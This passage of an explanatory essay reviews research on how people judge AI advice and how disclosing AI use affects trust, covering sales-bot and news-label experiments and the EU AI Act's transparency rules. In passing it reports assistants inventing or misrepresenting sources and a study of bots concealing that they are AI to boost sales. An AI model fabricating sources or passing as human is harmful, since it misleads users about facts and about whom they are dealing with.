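This 37-point gap is larger than any in the exam experiment, where participants had no documents and the gap was at most 21 points. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, and the fact-checking experiment had no group without access to the documents. Still, a larger gap would be expected if people judge AI advice better when they have something to check it against.

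Of the people who got only the repeated verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got a real explanation. Those two groups did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and made mismatches easy to see. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

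People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less often (−0.29). "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant explained. Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 7% and 8% of the differences between people.

It is also unclear whether doubt led participants to read the documents or reading the documents led them to doubt the AI. They reported their trust after eight claims, half of which the AI had got wrong, so someone who read the documents carefully would have noticed more of its mistakes and trusted it less. The quotation suggests that doubt came first in at least some cases.

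One of the paper's other trust figures contains an error. Across all 208 people, those who trusted the AI more also followed its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed a lot in how much they trusted the AI, and they did not. The overall figure is more believable, since it would be odd for trusting people to follow the AI less.

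If doubt leads people to check sources, sources mostly help people who were already suspicious. Users who trust a wrong answer are the least likely to check, though they would benefit most from it.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try a health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when its style was more conversational. Some versions had a warning icon, a button for checking the answer, or a check that users had to click through before they could continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked on a check, and the warning icon alone had no effect. Nearly half of those who had the option to check used it. A compulsory check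 would also reach users who trust the assistant, but it would require everybody to click on every answer, and people may learn to click without reading.

### Reasoning, a summary or sources

The best argument for showing the full reasoning is that it gives people more to judge. In the exam experiment, people who saw it accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they grew suspicious when the reasoning made little sense. The companies recommend reading what they do show. Google tells developers to read the summary when an answer isn't what they expected, and Anthropic, on its help page, suggests opening it for learning and verification.

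User preference is a weaker argument. Brown's "aha" moment shows that the reasoning impressed people, but it might have impressed them just as much if it had been wrong. Participants in the exam experiment rated the raw text the least helpful of the four and preferred the one-sided argument, which led them to accept wrong answers most often.

A summary is practical because it is short and a company can filter it. It is still unclear whether it helps people judge answers as well as the full text does, because the rates of correct judgements, 56.2% and 60.4%, are too close to separate with about 25 people in each group. Users cannot compare the summary with the original, so they have to trust that the company left out nothing important.

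Sources offer a different kind of check, because the user can compare the answer with a document that the model did not write. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But sources can fail in several ways:

- Few people open a link that takes them to another page.
- An assistant can misrepresent a document or invent one. One of the eight interviewees had followed links to "websites that didn't exist".
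- People judge documents by their appearance. The fact-checking experiment left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Designers can do something about the first two. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three people opened none. The interviewees likewise preferred a source that unfolds below the answer, with the relevant passage quoted next to the claim it supports. A quotation also makes an invented source easier to catch, if the software copies it from the real page rather than letting the model write it. The security assistant's screenshots met that condition.

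For the labetalol question, the most useful addition would probably be the line from the drug's label that gives the starting dose, placed directly below the answer. For the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, there may be no page that gives the answer, so without the assistant's working the user may have nothing to check.

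## Telling people that an AI is involved

People who open a chat assistant know they are dealing with an AI, even if the company hides most of its reasoning, but people who answer the phone or read a news article may not realize an AI is involved. A company that expects them to react badly could avoid this by not telling them, and experiments on disclosure suggest that this would often work, at least until people found out.

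### A bot on the phone

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) report a field experiment with more than 6,200 people who received sales calls. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to a highly structured call from a chatbot or a human worker. In some of the bot's calls, customers learned before the conversation began that the caller was a bot.

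When customers were not told that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to slightly below the level of inexperienced workers.

People hanging up accounted for only part of the drop. Customers who knew about the bot were also curt with it, their calls were much shorter, and they saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice against machines, because the bot was objectively competent.

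That is only partly convincing, because the bot's skill was in selling. A purchase rate doesn't show whether customers needed the product, so we can't tell how many refusals were mistakes (in effect, underreliance) and how many were good decisions that a smoother conversation would have prevented.

Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later and when customers had used AI before. Late disclosure may do less harm because customers have already judged the bot by how it handled the conversation, or because they find it awkward to back out. The drop might be smaller today, since the experiment predates the current chat assistants and more customers have probably now used AI. But today's customers may also be better at guessing that they are talking to a bot. In *Chatbots can help improve sales* (Fox School of Business, 2020), Luo said that sales also fall if the customer "realizes it's just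 a robot on the line". Concealment therefore protects sales only as long as the bot can pass as a person.

### Professors, designers and job applicants who admit using AI

Later research has looked more at people who use AI in their own work. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors.

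These experiments measured trust in the person using AI, not acceptance of the system. A student may distrust a professor who grades with AI but still have to accept the grade. Trust in the person still matters for advice, because doctors, consultants and nurses often pass on a system's recommendations.

Disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the figures:

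- Students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed it.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a clear "AI penalty" in a preregistered experiment with 547 people, both for texts an AI wrote and for texts people wrote with its help.

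Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty through legitimacy, the perception that someone's actions are appropriate in their setting. People expect human effort and judgement in writing, grading or design, so someone who discloses AI use admits to departing from a norm they would otherwise appear to follow. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann add that a disclosure meant to reassure people draws their attention to the practice and makes them wonder whether it is acceptable. Glessmer (2025), summarizing the argument in a blog post on the paper, writes that breaking the rules loses much more trust than following them earns.

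The grading experiment offers some support for this account. According to Glessmer, students also trusted the professor who used AI less than one who used a teaching assistant. Both professors had handed off the grading, so the students can't have objected simply to the professor not doing the work. Unlike using a teaching assistant, using AI to grade was not normal at a university.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tried to find out what people mean when they consider AI use improper. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who says that she has started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six of them had concerns, and these 76 wrote about three kinds of legitimacy. The researchers matched each kind to a more specific worry:

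| Kind of legitimacy | The worry | What a participant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (it is how things are done) | It isn't typical | "isn't something that is common practice" |
| Pragmatic (she is doing her job) | She isn't committed | "taking the easy route" |
| Moral (it is right and sincere) | It isn't authentic | "could be seen as insincere" |

The answers fit the researchers' scheme, but the questions steered people towards it. The question on cognitive legitimacy defined it as whether an activity is "seen as common practice", and many participants replied that using ChatGPT wasn't. The question on moral legitimacy mentioned sincerity. ChatGPT also scored the answers, although the researchers checked its scores.

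A follow-up experiment, in which people judged a manager who either had or hadn't disclosed AI use, is better evidence. Disclosure made the manager's behaviour seem less typical, which lowered her perceived commitment and authenticity, and in turn trust in her, though this order comes mainly from theory. If people simply disliked her, they would probably have rated her lower on all of these measures.

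### Softer wording, and getting caught

Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of removing the trust penalty. They had people disclose that AI had only done proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. They compared voluntary with mandatory disclosure, and audiences that already knew about the AI with audiences that didn't. Trust fell in every case, and calling the AI a mere tool didn't help either.

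Evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but still lost some. Being familiar with AI or using it often did not reduce the loss, and Schilke and Reimann note that people condemn others for using AI while using it themselves. This seems to conflict with the sales experiment, where experience helped, but the customers there were judging a bot, while Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging a person. Experience with AI may teach someone that a bot can be competent without changing their view of a colleague who relies on one.

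A dislike of algorithms also doesn't fully explain the penalty. Glessmer quotes the paper's finding that people trusted someone who used AI less than they trusted an AI doing the same task alone. This complicates decision support, where the usual safeguard is to put a person between the AI and the people its advice affects. Glessmer also quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues (2025), in which people rated an AI's answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers but trusted answers more when they were labeled as coming from a doctor. The label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve ratings.

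People lost more trust when others exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party, for instance through an AI detector, is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure may therefore be the better policy.

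Even if being exposed loses more trust than disclosing AI use, disclosure is the better choice only when exposure is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 24. People who conceal their AI use lose the 24 points only if they are caught, so they lose less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above 16 ÷ 24, or about 67%. Few people who use AI to polish an email are that likely to be caught. Schilke and Reimann recommend that organizations with a compulsory disclosure policy enforce it with AI detectors, but Glessmer doubts that detectors are good enough. As long as concealment is safe, the loss of trust from disclosing gives people a reason to hide their AI use, and the people who disclose it are the ones who lose trust.

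### Labels on news articles

News outlets also have to decide whether to tell readers that they use AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. The article also presents research by Cian and colleagues, who found that the more openly news outlets disclose AI, the less readers trust them.

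Much of the earlier research tested a bare "AI-generated" label. In one experiment, the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* and investigate whether a more informative label would do better.

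In one study, 40 people each read 12 short articles, in three sessions of four. ChatGPT had produced all the articles from real news stories, either making very small changes or rewriting most of the text. The articles in the first session had no labels. In the other two sessions, one group saw a one-line label, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that described which steps the AI had carried out, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

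Participants rated whether each article was fair, unbiased and accurate. They could also spend a token to see its source, and at the end of each session they chose whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet. The researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read the label in at least one session, leaving 34.

| | No label | One line | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
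| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions that ended in a subscription | 17 of 34 | 14 of 32 | 10 of 36 |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that the detailed label reduced trust but the one-line label did not. Trust fell only for lifestyle articles, from an average of 9.94 without a label to 9.18 with the detailed one. It hardly changed for political articles, which is the opposite of what some earlier studies had found. Subscriptions also fell, but the overall drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant only when the AI had written most of the text.

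Checking the source lets a reader find out whether an article is right, but the rise in checking may be partly due to the order of the sessions. The unlabelled session always came first, and the researchers had falsely told participants that the tokens they used to check sources were limited. Participants may therefore have saved tokens early on and used them later. Eight said they had used a token because they had reached the last article. Curiosity about the topic was a more common reason for checking than distrust.

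The detailed label lowered subscriptions even though it gave readers assurances such as human review and a way to report mistakes. Schilke and Reimann's softer wordings had failed in a similar way. Still, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed label to the single line, saying it was more transparent. The nurse planners had similarly praised explanations that did not change their decisions.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organizations could favour short labels because they keep readers' trust while meeting the duty to be open. But short labels may keep that trust by telling readers very little. The label for lightly edited articles was "An AI tool was used to add an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would understand it.

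Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a project in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put AI disclosures into real stories. The disclosures both helped and hurt audiences' trust.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, the AI Act now settles some of these choices. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the official text of the transparency rules, which divide duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use one in their work.

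- Providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Standard editing help is exempt.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for real ones. In an obviously artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough.
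- Deployers must disclose that an AI generated or altered a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.
- Deployers must tell people when they use a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits such as their faces.

There are also exceptions for law enforcement. The information must be clear, and people must get it no later than when they first interact with the system or see the content.

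All of these duties now apply. They took effect on 2 August 2026, except that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In Europe today, the 2019 sales bot would have to tell people it is an AI, and the late disclosure that protected sales would come too late. For phone calls, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a spoken statement at the beginning. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. A system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks.

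The exception for obvious cases turns on whether a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realize they were dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this narrowly. Knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean that people recognize one when they meet it, so the exception covers only cases where almost no doubt remains. If children, elderly people or others who may be less able to tell are likely to use the system, the provider has to take them into account. The guidelines give many examples, including these:

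| Situation | Must people be told? |
|---|---|
| A help-desk chatbot on a website | Yes |
| A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes |
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | No, because the AI is obvious |
| An office assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI | No, because the AI is obvious |
| A chat system that helps trained health professionals with diagnosis | No, because the AI is obvious |
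| Software that predicts machine failures in a factory | No, because nobody converses with it |
| A customer service worker who uses AI to help write replies | No, because the customer is dealing with a person |

So the chatbot rule does not cover most systems that advise people at work. A pump operator could lawfully get an alarm labelled "monitoring system" with no mention of AI. Under separate rules, deployers of high-risk systems that help make decisions about people will have to inform those people. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

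The law also doesn't require people to disclose that they used AI to write an ordinary email, and a newspaper can publish an AI-drafted story without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. Business Insider's policy could therefore be legal in Europe, depending on how carefully its editors read the drafts.

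Marking AI content so that software can detect it doesn't tell readers that an AI was involved. Anthropic told Axios that readers won't be able to distinguish its watermarked text from other text, and that it plans to offer users a tool for detecting the watermark. A reader who doesn't suspect that an AI was involved has no reason to use the tool.

### Whether people have a right to know

The Commission's guidelines justify disclosure partly by its effects, such as less fraud and manipulation, and partly by respect for people's autonomy and dignity. The second reason would hold even if disclosure made people reject good advice. If a customer would have hung up on a bot, a company that hides the bot gets a conversation, and perhaps a sale, that the customer would have refused. On this view, the 80% drop in sales is not an argument against disclosure, because it roughly measures how much the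 company was gaining from customers' ignorance.

The best argument for not telling people is that true information can make decisions worse. Orchestras often hold auditions behind a screen because seeing a player may sway judges for reasons unrelated to the music. If people wrongly believe that an AI knows less than a human, hiding the AI could help them judge its advice on its merits. This matters most when the advice is good and rejecting it is harmful, as with a warning about a dangerous drug dose.

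But unlike the customer on the phone, the judges at an audition know about the screen and have agreed to it. A company could ask for that kind of agreement by announcing that some of its calls come from an AI. Prajod and colleagues cite research in which news audiences preferred general statements of this sort to a label on every article about routine matters. The Commission does not accept such statements for chatbots, and its guidelines list "Services on this website use AI" as too general.

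Hiding the AI also doesn't make people better judges of advice. Participants in Shekar's study trusted answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, and that labelling could also raise trust in a wrong answer. A company that hid the AI to overcome a prejudice against machines would replace that prejudice with one in favour of people. Giving users something to check, such as the line from the drug's label, addresses the prejudice without deceiving anyone.

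The argument for a right to know is weaker when the user has no false belief to correct. A pump operator who gets an automatic alarm knows that a machine raised it, and probably doesn't much care whether it used a neural network or a fixed threshold. Someone who believes they are talking to a person is mistaken about something more basic, and may be polite, feel obliged, or confide things they wouldn't type into a form.

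### When everything carries a label

Even people who accept the right to know may object to labelling everything, because readers may misread the label. The paper on the headline experiment suggests that people took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. If so, the label gave many readers a false belief about articles that an editor had checked. It also lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The Commission hopes that disclosure will let people "calibrate their trust", but that would require trust to fall more for false headlines than for true ones.

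If everything has an AI label, readers also can't use the label to judge quality. Suppose that 10 of every 100 articles contain a serious error. If 20 articles are labelled and 6 of them contain errors, a labelled article has a 30% chance of containing one, and the label is a useful warning. If 90 articles are labelled and 9 of them contain errors, the chance is 10%, the same as for any article. Readers could still learn from the label where the text came from, which is all that the right to know demands, but they would have little reason to look at it.

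Six of Prajod's 40 participants missed or skipped a label even though the researchers had told them to read it, and others compared long disclosures to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness" in its guidelines, and considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough for most chatbots. It expects repeated reminders only in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health advice or conversations with children.

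Since detailed labels get skipped and short ones are vague, 15 of the 34 readers, including eight of the 11 who had preferred the single line, suggested a short label that opens to show more. Prajod and colleagues didn't test this version. Readers of the Blendle news app rarely opened its explanations, so most people would probably see only the short line, which would have to be accurate by itself. "An AI drafted this article and an editor checked it" is about as short as the lines in the experiment and much clearer.
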